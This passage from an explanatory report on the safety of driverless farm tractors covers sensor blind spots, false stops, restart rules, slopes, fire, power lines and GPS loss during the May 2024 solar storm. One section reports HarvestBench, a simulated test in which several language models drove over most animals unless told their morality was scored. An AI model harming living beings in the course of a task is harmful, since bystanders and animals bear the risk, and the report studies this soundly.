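In *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera*, Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues (2025) measured the distance error of a common stereo depth camera. On an Italian university farm, they placed a one-square-metre grey panel 4, 8, 12 and 16 m from the camera, straight ahead and at three angles to the side. They ran 128 trials, half at noon in sunshine and half near sunset under cloud. Most errors were below 1 m when the panel was within 8 m, but errors reached 3.5 m at longer distances.

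The camera sometimes overestimated distance, which could make a tractor brake too late. Near sunset, for example, it measured a panel 16 m straight ahead as almost 18 m away. In that light, which at 14,000 lux was still far brighter than an office, the camera's high-accuracy setting returned a valid distance for fewer than 10% of the panel's pixels. Rossi and colleagues fitted a correction that reduced the typical error to about half a metre, but they appear to have tested it on the same readings they used to fit it.

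The trials cannot provide a miss rate for people because they used a panel, and people may crouch or wear camouflage. But they show that this camera, used alone, is a poor choice for a tractor at 12 mph, which needs a detection range of 17 m even on dry ground. It could work for a machine at 3 mph, which needs only 5 m.

Measuring miss rates properly requires moving a realistic target through the sensor's whole detection area in all kinds of weather. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, built an outdoor test stand that does this with a child-sized dummy. It records the dummy's position every six milliseconds and whether the sensor reports a detection, then maps both misses inside the area and unexpected detections outside it. *Intelligent Sensing and Adaptive Control for Low-Loss Soybean Harvesting*, a 2026 review, found that published studies on crops do not consistently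 measure how accuracy changes with dust, vibration, light or dense foliage.

### People and animals that are hard to detect

**A person lying down** is perhaps 25 cm high. The rover's lidar, at 80 cm, would pass over them. A lidar on a tractor roof points downwards, but beams 2 degrees apart are 60 cm apart at a distance of 17 m, so the person can fit between two of them.

Cameras have enough resolution, but their software may have been trained mostly on images of people standing. *FrustumFusionNets* (2025) describes images, recorded from a tractor, of people sitting, squatting and leaning. This is an improvement, but the postures it names do not include lying down. Test rules can also leave out the hardest cases. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) combines lidar with colour and thermal cameras to find people in search and rescue. Its evaluation includes some partly buried people but excludes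 anyone with fewer than five lidar points on them. If a manufacturer of farm machines used the same rule, its test score would rise even though its machines were no safer.

Crop can hide a person from every sensor on the roof. Suppose someone is lying in a gap half a metre wide in wheat 60 cm high, and the camera is 3 m above the ground. The wheat in front of the gap blocks the view until the camera is about 4 m away. If the camera sits 3 m behind the front of the machine, the machine has only 1 m to stop. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it could go no faster than 2.8 mph, which is slower than a combine normally harvests. Without the gap, the camera might not detect the person at all. Better software cannot solve this, so the farm has to keep people out of tall crop, search it first or run the machine very slowly.

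A fawn in long grass is even harder to detect. Young roe deer lie motionless when danger approaches, so radar has no movement to pick up, and their coats blend in with the grass. A thermal camera has a clearer view from above the field, because from the side the stems block the animal's heat. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* describes drone searches at a height of 40 m, where each pixel covers about 5.75 cm and a 20 cm fawn fills roughly 3.5 by 3.5 pixels. The recommended minimum is 3 by 3 pixels, so the fawn would appear too small if the drone flew above about 46 m. At 5 m/s, with an image 36.8 m wide, the drone could cover 10 hectares in about nine minutes, not counting turns.

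Such a search works best shortly before mowing, while the ground is cool and before the animals move. Someone still has to check the images. In *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, observers had more trouble identifying animals among flattened reeds and at first mistook some rubbish for animals. The same flight could also find a person asleep in the crop, so it is worth making even where there are no deer.

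The detection area must be at least as wide as the implement, and wider in turns, when the implement's outer end swings. For example, a 10 m wide cultivator behind a 3 m wide tractor sticks out 3.5 m on each side, so a worker standing 2 m from the side of the tractor is clear of its wheels but in the cultivator's path. A system that checks only the strip in front of the tractor will drive past this worker and hit them with the cultivator.

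The earlier tractor in the kiwifruit thesis had blind spots below its front sensors, at its sides and at its rear. Small machines have a similar weakness. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) identifies the riskiest case for a strawberry robot as a person approaching from the side while the robot changes rows. Cameras facing every direction help, but the implement's frame can hide someone crouching behind it to clear a blockage. The surest check before a restart is for a person to walk round the machine.

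### Misses, false stops and overrides

Detection software usually gives each possible obstacle a score and stops the machine when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer people, including those who are half hidden, but the machine stops more often for shadows and tall weeds.

Even a small error rate can cause frequent false stops. At ten images a second, a tractor analyses 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 images with no obstacle triggers a stop, that makes about 29 false stops, or one every 17 minutes. The manufacturer could require three detections in a row, which would filter out false detections that last only one or two images. A shadow that stays in view could still trigger a stop, and waiting for the third image takes another 0.2 seconds, during which a tractor at 12 mph travels 1.1 m.

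Although a stationary tractor hurts nobody, each false stop affects how the supervisor treats the next alert. Suppose that better software has cut false stops to three per shift, and that a person steps into the tractor's path once in 50 shifts. The supervisor then deals with 150 false stops for every real one. After the first few dozen, most people will expect the picture on their phone to show another weed, and some will press resume after only a glance. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it gets worse when one supervisor receives alerts from several machines.

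The supervisor also has practical reasons to override. Rain may be coming, the field may be half an hour's drive away, and an idle tractor costs money. The needless stops that the Deere dealer described were therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Sabanto's 60-second override is reasonable for someone who has studied the scene, but a supervisor who uses it out of habit can override the machine when it has correctly detected a person.

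Manufacturers can ease the trade-off by having the tractor slow down first when it detects a doubtful object. Slowing from 12 to 6 mph cuts the stopping distance on dry ground from 9.9 m to 3.1 m, so the tractor can collect more images before it has to stop. If the object is a weed, the farm loses a few seconds and the supervisor needs no alert. The tractor should still stop at once for a confident detection, or for any detection inside the stopping distance.

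## What the machine should do when something goes wrong

When a sensor detects a danger or a fault, the driving system usually stops the machine. This is nearly always the right response on level ground, but it can make things worse on a wet slope or in burning stubble. A tractor that has stopped safely can still injure someone when it starts again.

### Choosing a response

A machine should normally try the possible responses in this order:

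1. Slow down, if the detection is doubtful and the object is still beyond the stopping distance.
2. Stop, if the detection is confident or the object is close.
3. Switch off the implement at the same moment, if it has moving parts.
4. Call the supervisor, with a picture and the cause of the stop.
5. Go round the object, once it is clear what the object is.
6. Retreat along its own tracks, if staying put is itself dangerous.

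The 2018 edition of ISO's standard for driverless farm machines, since replaced, used a similar gradation. The moving machine or its implement could harm an obstacle inside the "hazard zone". A larger "warning zone" surrounds it, giving the machine room for a milder response first.

Switching off the implement requires care. A mower's blades keep turning for several seconds after the power is cut. A raised cultivator should stay raised, because lowering it could crush the person the tractor stopped for. The tractor and the implement may also come from different manufacturers, and the 2018 standard did not cover communication between them. At a trade-show panel reported by iVT International, Agni Biswas, an engineer at the component maker Danfoss, said that failures typically come from disconnects between subsystems that the safety analysis missed. One example would be a stop command that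 halts a tractor but leaves its baler running.

When the machine steers around an object, it leaves a patch of ground unworked. A Deere manager told Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022) that the farmer can come back later to remove the object and finish the patch. The detour has to be wide enough for the implement as well as the tractor.

Retreating is the last option because the machine has to move again, often backwards, with an implement blocking part of its view. It must also stay within the operating zone, even when something has gone wrong, because there may be a footpath beyond the boundary.

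All of these responses come late in the process of controlling risk. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) first lists ways to avoid a risk, remove its source or make an incident less likely. A mine can also limit the consequences by changing a vehicle's route or reducing its speed. Systems that fail to a safe state come after these, as a contingency. Grain Producers Australia adapted the list for farms but replaced the change of route with a limit on the area of operation. That suits a tractor that works alone in one field, but it gives less guidance on what the tractor should do if its planned path becomes dangerous during a job.

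### Who may restart it

People tend to walk up to a stopped machine. They may be checking what is wrong, pulling straw out of the implement or leaning on a wheel to make a phone call when it starts again, so a restart can be more dangerous than the work before it.

The current standard, ISO 18497-1, refers designers to ISO 13849-1, a general standard for safety-related control systems, which separates resetting a machine from starting it. A phone app can easily merge the two. A manual reset is a deliberate act that works only if all the safeguards are operating, and it must not set anything in motion. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command. Whether a person has to confirm the reset depends on the risk assessment. A tractor that restarts by itself when dust clears can therefore be acceptable, provided that the manufacturer has considered who might have walked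 up to it in the meantime.

When Deere's early autonomous system stopped a tractor, several people other than the farmer independently reviewed the tractor's images, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). If they all agreed that it was a false alarm, they restarted the tractor. The whole process took about 23 seconds. Deere later bought SparkAI, the New York company that supplied this kind of review. Miller's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) explains that the farmer learned of these false alarms only from a report at the end of the job. The farmer still decided what to do about real obstacles.

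This arrangement improves safety by sparing the supervisor dozens of pointless alerts. However, the farmer may see the tractor standing still, assume it has broken down and walk over to it while a reviewer in another state is clearing it to move. A person walks about 34 m in 23 seconds, so someone may have entered the field since the reviewers' images were taken. Using several reviewers does not help, because they all look at the same images. The tractor has to scan its surroundings again immediately before it moves, and sound its horn early enough for someone to get clear.

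Even a fresh scan can miss a person at the implement. Deere's 2022 software sorted every pixel into one of five categories, and the tractor would not stop for pixels classed as "implement", the equipment attached to it. A colleague reaching into the implement's frame to clear a blockage would appear as a small patch within a large area that the tractor ignores.

The reviewers share responsibility for the machine even though they are far from the field. ISO counts "providing exception handling information to a machine" as operator interaction, so a reviewer who classifies a shape as a shadow is doing part of an operator's job. A 2015 draft of the older standard defined the remote operator more directly, as a person who can stop or restart the machine over a wireless link.

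A reasonable set of restart rules would depend on why the machine stopped:

| Cause of the stop | Who may restart the machine | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Dust or fog | The driving system | Visibility has stayed above the restart limit, and a new scan is clear |
| Suspected false alarm | A trained reviewer or the supervisor, remotely | Live pictures from every side, and whether anyone is on the way to the machine |
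| A real object | The supervisor, remotely | The way round is inside the zone and wide enough for the implement |
| A person | Someone who can see the whole area round the machine | The person has left and knows that the machine is about to move |
| Blocked implement or mechanical fault | The person who fixed it | Nobody is touching the machine, and all guards are back in place |
| Too much tilt or wheel slip | Someone at the machine | The ground will hold it, and the new route avoids the same spot |
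| Collision, fire or electrical contact | Nobody, until a competent person has inspected it | Damage to brakes, steering, sensors and fuel lines |

Before clearing a blockage, a person should turn off the machine using a switch on the machine itself that no phone can override. Otherwise, someone with access to the app could restart it without knowing the person is there.

The table also depends on the machine being able to report why it stopped. Stefano Fiorati of the tractor manufacturer CNH told the same panel in Cologne that a driverless machine has to monitor its own condition and report deterioration before it fails. Otherwise, he argued, it stops in the field without indicating what went wrong. The person sent to investigate may then stand beside the machine and restart it to see what happens.

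### When standing still is dangerous

The 2018 standard defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for operators and bystanders, even when the control system fully or partly fails. Standing still is not part of the definition, and the 2015 draft gave both shutdown and restricted operation as examples, so a machine that moves slowly to firmer ground could also be in a safe state.

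A good argument for always stopping is that the rule is easy to specify and test, and everyone near the machine knows what to expect. Each exception lets the driving system keep moving after something has gone wrong, and if the software applies one by mistake, the tractor may hit a person it should have stopped for. A manufacturer should therefore allow the machine to keep moving only when its sensors have detected a specific reason to do so, such as a slide or a fire, and the way ahead is clear. If the cause is unknown, the machine should stop.

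### Losing grip on a steep slope

On a descent, the first sign of lost grip is that the wheels turn more slowly than the tractor is moving. On a side slope, the tractor drifts below its planned line even though it is steering correctly. Large modern tractors already measure wheel speed, ground speed and tilt, so detecting either sign mainly requires software.

When a tractor starts to slide down a slope, it should release the brakes until the wheels roll again, steer straight downhill and leave a cultivator in the ground as a drag. It can then stop where the slope eases. Braking hard is the wrong response because it can lock the wheels. On wet grass over clay, the tyres may have only enough grip for a braking force of 20% of the tractor's weight, and gravity pulls the tractor down a 20% slope with almost the same force. With its wheels locked, the tractor keeps sliding at the same speed and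 cannot steer.

If someone is standing at the bottom of the slope, none of these choices is good. The only reliable protection is to leave the slope out of the operating zone. A person has to judge when an ordinary slope has become slippery, since one that was safe at four in the afternoon may be covered in dew by ten at night.

A tractor that slides sideways may also hit a rut and tip over. On a firm, even slope, it tips sideways when its centre of gravity is no longer above the ground between its wheels:

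tan(tipping angle) = half the track width ÷ height of the centre of gravity

The track width is the distance between the centres of the left and right wheels. For a tractor with a track width of 2 m and a centre of gravity 1.1 m above the ground, half the track width divided by the height is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees. Hardly anyone cultivates land that steep, but tractors overturn on much gentler slopes.

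Most of the difference comes from movement. If this tractor turns uphill at 12 mph on a radius of 10 m, the sideways force acts like another 16 degrees of tilt, so it would tip on a slope of 26 degrees. If a downhill wheel then drops into a hole 30 cm deep, the limit falls to about 17 degrees, and the momentum of the roll lowers it further. A full tank or a raised implement lifts the centre of gravity. On many tractors, the front axle also pivots in the middle, so the front wheels do little to resist the start of a roll.

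The formula is therefore useful for setting a limit before the job but poor at predicting a particular accident. The 10% slope limit in the cultivation example by Felske and colleagues is under 6 degrees, which leaves a wide margin for holes and turns. Predicting a rollover while it develops is much harder. Researchers have built warning devices that use both the tilt and how fast it is changing. These can work when a tractor leans over gradually, but a hole can tip it without warning. American farm-safety trainers commonly teach that a tractor rearing over its back axle passes the point of no return in about three-quarters of a second. If the driving system needs half a second to react, the correction has about a quarter of a second to work.

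Buyers cannot easily find out how a particular machine responds when something goes wrong. John Deere promises a phone alert when the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical issue, but buyers can't tell from this whether it reacts to tilt.

### Sinking into mud

The 2018 standard defines an obstacle as an object "or ground condition" that can cause harm or be harmed, so a soft patch is an obstacle even if it looks like the rest of the field. Deere's tractor stops for standing water, but when soft ground lies under a dry crust, the first sign is that the wheels slip more while the engine works harder and the tractor slows down.

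The machine should reduce the pull before it stops. Raising the cultivator removes most of the load, and many tractors with drivers already raise a mounted implement slightly when wheel slip increases. If the tractor then regains its grip, it can back out the way it came, since that ground has just carried its weight. It makes sense to allow only one attempt over a few metres, because reversing with a trailed implement is awkward and repeated attempts do damage. When the wheels turn at 12 km/h and the tractor moves at 8 km/h, each tyre scrapes about 1.1 m along the soil every second. If the tractor stops moving while its wheels keep turning at that speed, they scrape three times as fast.

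Stopping early is safe for people here and mainly causes a delay. The danger comes during the recovery, which only people can do. Somebody has to test the ground on foot, decide where another tractor can stand and attach a strap or chain to a machine that may weigh 20 tonnes. A strap that breaks under that load can kill. The supervisor should not attempt the recovery alone at night, and the driving system must be switched off so the stuck tractor cannot start pulling by itself.

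### A fire in dry stubble

An overheated bearing or straw packed against a hot exhaust can start a fire. A temperature sensor at either place gives the earliest sign and is an example of the self-monitoring that Fiorati called for. If the temperature is rising but nothing is burning, the machine should stop on bare soil and call the supervisor.

Once the stubble is alight, the machine should not stop where it is, because the fire can destroy it and its fuel will feed the fire. A tillage tractor may have a safer place to stop only a few metres away, on the strip it has just cultivated, which is mostly bare soil. It should send the alert first, while its electronics still work, then drive onto that strip if the way is clear, stop, and shut off the engine and fuel. It should not cross the field to reach a gate, because burning straw would fall off it along the way.

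Current machines could respond badly to smoke. If the software on Deere's tractor misclassified smoke as dust, the tractor would wait in the smoke for the air to clear. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by programming the tractor to check temperatures before treating a cloud as dust, and to alert the supervisor if the cloud does not clear within a minute or two.

The machine should alert people to a fire quickly, because only they can call the fire service, warn the neighbours and decide where to cut a firebreak. A rule of thumb among fire researchers is that fire spreads through very dry grass at about a fifth of the wind speed. In a 30 km/h wind, that is 6 km/h, or 100 m a minute, so the front could be 3 km from the tractor by the time a supervisor who lives half an hour away arrives. Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned* names fire management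 as an issue for the Australian farm code and refers to concern about it in mining. Big mine vehicles often carry automatic extinguishers, which would be at least as useful on a tractor with nobody in the cab.

### Contact with a power line

In Britain, some power lines over farmland hang as little as 5.2 m above the ground, and an unfolding sprayer boom or a tipping trailer can reach higher. A cultivator is much lower, so a tractor pulling one is more likely to catch a pole's bracing wire or drive into a line that a storm has brought down than to touch one overhead.

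Sensors are bad at detecting thin wires. Lidar beams can pass above and below them. Two side-by-side cameras have trouble measuring the distance to a horizontal wire because every part of it looks the same, so the software cannot match the two images. The machine may therefore not detect a wire until it touches one, and the contact may appear as several electronic faults at once. The farm can prevent most contacts by marking lines and poles on the map and checking the field after a storm.

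A driver whose machine touches a power line is usually told to stay in the cab and, if possible, lower the raised part or drive clear to get out of danger. There is much less reason to move a tractor with nobody on board, and driving it away could drag the line down or pull it across a track. The machine should stop, block every remote restart and warn people to stay away.

After contact with a power line, the usual alert that the tractor has stopped and needs attention would be dangerous, because it could lead the supervisor to walk up and touch the tractor while it and the ground around it may be live. Electricity companies commonly advise people to stay at least 10 m away. Even if the wire is silent, it may not be safe, because the network may switch the line back on automatically after a fault. Only the electricity company can confirm that the line is dead, so the supervisor's job is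 to call the company and keep everyone else back.

### Stopping in another machine's path

When a tractor stops because of dust, the same dust can also hide it from other people. If visibility is 25 m, a pickup crossing the field at 30 km/h covers that distance in three seconds, and its driver may not know that the tractor has stopped.

The tractor's response should depend on the urgency. If a person is in its path, it must stop at once, then warn other traffic with lights, horn and a radio message. If it has a minor fault or is low on fuel, it can drive to a part of the field that other machines do not use before stopping. It should detect a conflict with another machine from that machine's transmitted position, long before a camera detects it, but many farm vehicles transmit nothing.

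In 2022, Deere avoided the problem by allowing only one autonomous tractor to work in a field at a time, according to Truck & Off-Highway Engineering. Deere already let several machines share a map of the ground they had covered, and planned to extend this to autonomous work. A shared map helps tractors divide up a field, but each one also needs to receive a signal within a second or two when another stops. The problem is harder for a driverless grain cart, which has to work close to harvesters and trucks.

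Mines deal with this by keeping people and driverless vehicles apart. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends this separation where possible, and Grain Producers Australia gives farms the same advice. A mine can close a haul road to other vehicles, but a farm may need everyone in the same field during harvest. Someone then has to direct the traffic, and that person should know when trucks are due and whether their drivers have seen the tractor before.

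### Who sets the price of caution

Every cautious response loses the farm some work. A tractor pulling a 10 m cultivator at 12 mph covers about 19 hectares an hour, so a 23-second review loses 0.12 hectares of work, while waiting half an hour for someone to arrive loses almost 10. The farm bears that loss, but a walker or an animal bears most of the risk if the tractor does not stop. The manufacturer balances the two when it decides how readily the machine should stop and what it may drive round.

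Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Deere's subsidiary Blue River, described the farmer's choice between going round an object and removing it as a business decision. That is true of a fallen branch, but if the obstacle is a person, the manufacturer should set the response and allow the farm to change it only to make it more cautious. Animals fall in between, since few people expect a tractor to stop for every mouse, but most would object if it ran over a dog.

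*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how general-purpose language models make this choice. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. An autopilot steered, and when something blocked the route, the model received a short text naming the object and listing the options. The model could drive over the object, swerve around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which took much more. Each tractor had more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

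The rocks and hay bales were controls. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, so a model that hit rocks had probably not understood the game. Driving over a bale or an animal had no penalty, so the bales showed whether a model was avoiding living things or obstacles in general.

The researchers ran 30 shifts per model under each of two briefings. In one, they told the models that they would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and "your morality", which was deliberately left undefined. The other omitted morality, and neither mentioned animals.

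| Model | Animals driven over, with morality | Hay bales driven over, with morality | Animals driven over, without morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | Not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
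| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The percentages are shares of encounters. No model hit more than 1% of the rocks, so all of them could follow a stated price. The single instruction about morality determined whether five models spared or killed nearly all the animals. It had almost no effect on Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, the two that do not reason step by step before answering. Sonnet 5 has no comparable figure because its reasoning was effectively off during the second set of runs.

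The models also killed more animals when swerving used more fuel, though this effect was much smaller. Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by about 4 percentage points over the same range, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Across all the fuel amounts tested, the effect was statistically significant for four of six models. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues interpret as protecting property.

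Four unrelated bullet points in the briefing mattered more than the fuel price. They described the tractor's controls and were left over from an earlier version of the game. When the researchers removed them, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini's from 38.7% to about 4%. Adding filler text of the same length did not raise Gemini's rate again, so the content of the bullets was responsible. A specific instruction worked much better than a vague one. When the briefing stated that the treatment of animals would be scored, both models tested, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, drove over fewer than 1% of them.

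HarvestBench is a text simulation, and some of the models' reasoning referred to it as a game. The briefing also repeatedly described driving over things as free and harmless to the tractor, and the paper gives no figures for human drivers, who might not swerve for a mouse either. Most importantly, the benchmark does not test the obstacle systems of machines on sale. Deere's 2022 software grouped animals, vehicles, buildings and rocks as large objects and stopped the tractor for any of them within about 10 m, regardless of fuel cost.

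The results are still a good reason not to give a general-purpose model this choice. A manufacturer could test a model thoroughly, find that it spares almost every animal, and then undo that result by adding a paragraph about fuel or steering to the model's instructions. Switching to a cheaper model could have the same effect. A fixed rule in the driving system, such as stopping for anything larger than a hare, is cruder, but engineers can test it and farmers can know what it is. The language model could still write the alert that explains the stop.

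The game's treatment of bad answers would also need to change on a real tractor, which should stay where it is when it gets no answer. In the game, when a model gave a malformed reply, the tractor drove over whatever was in front of it. This happened in only 0.2% of cases among the nine models, but the researchers had excluded two others, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because they gave no answer in 26.5% and 22.7% of encounters, respectively. A content filter had blocked Opus 5's replies in those encounters.

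## Losing the connection or the position signal

Hills, solar storms and deliberate interference can cut off the radio signals a tractor needs to stay in contact with its supervisor and determine its position, even when the tractor itself is working properly. The driving system then has to detect the loss by itself, often when nobody can send it instructions.

### The links a machine depends on

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. On its own, it is typically accurate to a few metres. To reduce the error, a second receiver at a known location measures how far off the satellite signals are, and the tractor's receiver corrects its own measurements by that amount. The most precise version, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), is accurate to about 3 cm. The correction can reach the tractor by radio from a base station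 that the farmer may own, over the mobile network, or from a satellite, usually for a subscription (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*).

| Link | What it provides | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The tractor's location | Following the planned route and staying inside the operating zone |
| Correction signal | Accuracy of centimetres instead of metres | Precise rows and a narrow margin at the boundary |
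| Mobile or satellite data | Alerts, live video and instructions | The supervisor's view of the machine, and any remote restart |
| Remote stop | A way to halt the machine from a distance | The only quick intervention open to a person outside |

If a tractor receives its position correction over the mobile network, a single dead spot can cut off the correction, the video and the app's pause button at once. A hand-held radio stop works without the mobile network, but its range is short, so it helps only while somebody is near the field.

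### Stopping when the messages stop

A remote stop that sends a message only when someone presses the button does not work if the link is down, and nobody discovers the lost link until they need to stop the machine.

Engineers solve the problem with a heartbeat, a short message that the remote control sends several times a second. Each message restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine stops, whether someone has pressed the stop button, the remote's battery has died or a hill has blocked the signal.

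Under *UC2_R_4*, a requirement from the European research project VALU3S, the connection to a remotely driven road vehicle must close after 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat. The project's requirement for farm robots, *UC6_R_10*, sets no time limit. To test it, a person switches off the remote control while the robot is steering itself along parallel lines, and the robot should stop in a safe state.

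At 12 mph, a tractor travels 2.7 m before this limit runs out, and braking on dry ground brings the total to 9.9 m. Each extra second in the limit adds 5.4 m.

A short limit becomes expensive where coverage is poor. Suppose that the link drops for more than half a second 40 times in an eight-hour shift. Ten of those gaps last more than two seconds, and two last more than ten. If each stop costs a minute while the tractor scans its surroundings, sounds its horn and gets going again, a tractor with a 10 m cultivator loses the following amounts of work:

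| Time limit | Distance to standstill | Stops per shift | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 9.9 m | 40 | 13 hectares |
| 2 seconds | 18 m | 10 | 3 hectares |
| 10 seconds | 61 m | 2 | 0.6 hectares |

Few farmers would put up with 40 stops a shift. A specialist quoted in Mondo Macchina's *Safety and security in the autonomous ecosystem* warns that customers will reject a very safe machine if it keeps mistaking plants for obstacles and stopping. They would probably be no more patient with stops caused by a weak phone signal. But a ten-second limit makes the remote stop almost useless to someone standing 30 m in front of the tractor.

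Using two limits makes more sense. A hand-held stop for people working near the machine can have a limit of half a second, because its radio link is short and usually reliable. The supervisor's phone link can have a limit of several minutes, but only if nothing that protects people depends on the phone, since a tractor at 12 mph travels two miles in ten minutes.

When the connection returns, the machine should also check whether anyone pressed stop during the outage. Otherwise it could drive off again just after a person tried to stop it.

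### What has to run on the machine

A function must run on the machine if losing it while the link is down could get someone hurt. This includes detecting people, braking, switching off the implement, checking the boundary and monitoring for faults. The heartbeat timer must also run on the machine, because a distant server could not stop a machine it had lost contact with. Decisions that can wait while the tractor stands still, such as how to get round a fallen branch, can be made remotely.

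The industry report described by FarmingUK similarly calls for equipment that processes information on board and continues to operate safely when the connection drops, because mobile coverage in the countryside is poor.

Even with a perfect link, a remote stop would not be enough. Suppose a supervisor is already watching live video when a child runs in front of the tractor. The video arrives half a second late, the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react and press stop, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds. The tractor travels 11.8 m before it starts to brake and stops after a total of 19 m, almost twice the distance it would need with on-board detection.

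A remote stop is still useful for dangers the sensors miss. For example, a neighbour who sees smoke can phone the supervisor, who can halt the tractor before it drags burning straw across the field.

The farm owns some of the equipment that these links depend on. Grain Producers Australia expects owners to audit any radios, positioning equipment and Wi-Fi they supply for security and compatibility with the machine. Whoever drives round the field to map it could also record the phone signal, so that the farm knows about dead spots before the tractor reaches them.

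### How much room to leave at the boundary

The driving system has to start braking while the tractor is still well inside its operating zone. A cautious margin, measured from the satellite receiver to the boundary, is:

margin = position error + distance travelled before standstill + implement overhang

If a tractor has its receiver in the middle of its roof and a 10 m cultivator that reaches 5 m to each side, the margin at 12 mph with a working correction signal is 14.9 m. This is the sum of 0.03 m of position error, 9.9 m of stopping distance and 5 m of cultivator reach, so the position error hardly matters. Slowing to 3 mph near the edge shortens the stopping distance to 1.1 m and the margin to about 6 m.

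Once the correction is lost, the error may grow to about 3 m on an ordinary day, which raises the margin at 12 mph to 18 m. GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* describes much larger errors during the solar storm of May 2024, of 10 to 20 m in the southwestern United States and up to 70 m in the central states. The table shows how such errors would affect a square field of 16 hectares.

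| Position signal | Error | Margin at 12 mph | Land the cultivator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction working | 0.03 m | 15 m | 14.5 hectares |
| Correction lost, ordinary day | 3 m | 18 m | 14.0 hectares |
| May 2024, southwestern states | 20 m | 35 m | 11.6 hectares |
| May 2024, central states | 70 m | 85 m | 5.8 hectares |

Because an 85 m margin is impractical for every job, the tractor should slow down when it loses its correction signal, and stop if it is already inside that wider margin or can no longer estimate its error. It can estimate its position over the last few metres by counting wheel turns and measuring changes of direction with a gyroscope.

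The more dangerous case is a receiver that reports a wrong position as a good one. ISO's draft standard on operating zones lists satellite errors and signals that arrive by an indirect path among the typical reasons a machine may detect a boundary late or not at all.

Comparing the movement the receiver reports with the distance the wheels have rolled catches some of these errors. If the reported position jumps 10 m in a second while the wheels have rolled only 5.4 m, the driving system should treat the position as unreliable. A drift of 5 cm a second is much harder to detect, but adds up to 3 m in a minute. Cameras and lidar can help where there are landmarks, but a large bare field has few. CNH's cabless R4 tractor can work without satellite positioning, according to iVT International, but it is designed for vineyards and orchards, where it can steer by the rows of plants.

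### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, a cloud of material from the sun reached the Earth and caused a G5 geomagnetic storm, the highest grade. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) notes that no storm had reached that level since October 2003. The 2024 storm arrived in the middle of corn planting, which rain had already delayed in several states. Farmers used automated guidance on 72% of planted land in the United States, according to the latest figures that Griffin and colleagues cite.

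Particles from the storm knocked electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. The extra electrons bent and delayed the satellite signals passing through, or made them flicker until receivers lost track of them. Correction signals could not fully fix these errors because they rely on the base station and the tractor receiving satellite signals through much the same atmosphere. During the storm, conditions changed steeply over short distances, so a correction could be wrong for a tractor some miles away. Construction Equipment's *Solar activity knocks out GPS* reports that a Deere dealer serving Kansas and Nebraska advised customers to turn RTK off.

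When a solar storm disrupted GPS, many tractors stopped. In 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, a Nebraska farmer says they were all sitting at the ends of the field. Others lurched back and forth until the drivers took over or gave up, according to a woman in *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* whose cousins were planting that night. FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops* describes similar behaviour.

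Those tractors had someone in the seat who could grab the wheel. A driverless tractor that starts lurching has to detect that its position reading is implausible and stop by itself. In *How the sun threatens your nuts*, Terry Griffin, the economist who led the corn study, proposes an in-cab alert for unreliable signals. An autonomous machine needs the same alert to trigger its brakes.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Griffin and colleagues put the lost corn production in 12 Midwestern states at between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion, and the loss for a typical Illinois farm that depended on satellite guidance at $12,000 to $17,000. The regional range is so large because they had to assume how many farms the outage delayed and how much late planting reduces yield. In AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline*, a farm lender mentioned scattered delays but no major disruption,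 and one dealer's correction network had recovered fairly quickly.

John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* reports that two older receiver models seemed to suffer most, while the newest tracks about 40 satellites and discards disturbed signals. Deere claims that the newest model stays accurate whatever happens in space, but Deere sells the receiver, and one storm is little evidence for the claim. Another severe storm in November 2025 caused position errors of about 30 feet (9 m) and affected farming, according to RNTF's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)* (2026).

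### Jamming and false signals

Satellite signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a low-power transmitter can overpower them. This is called jamming, and a receiver can usually detect that it has lost the signal. Spoofing is worse because the transmitter sends false signals that the receiver processes as real.

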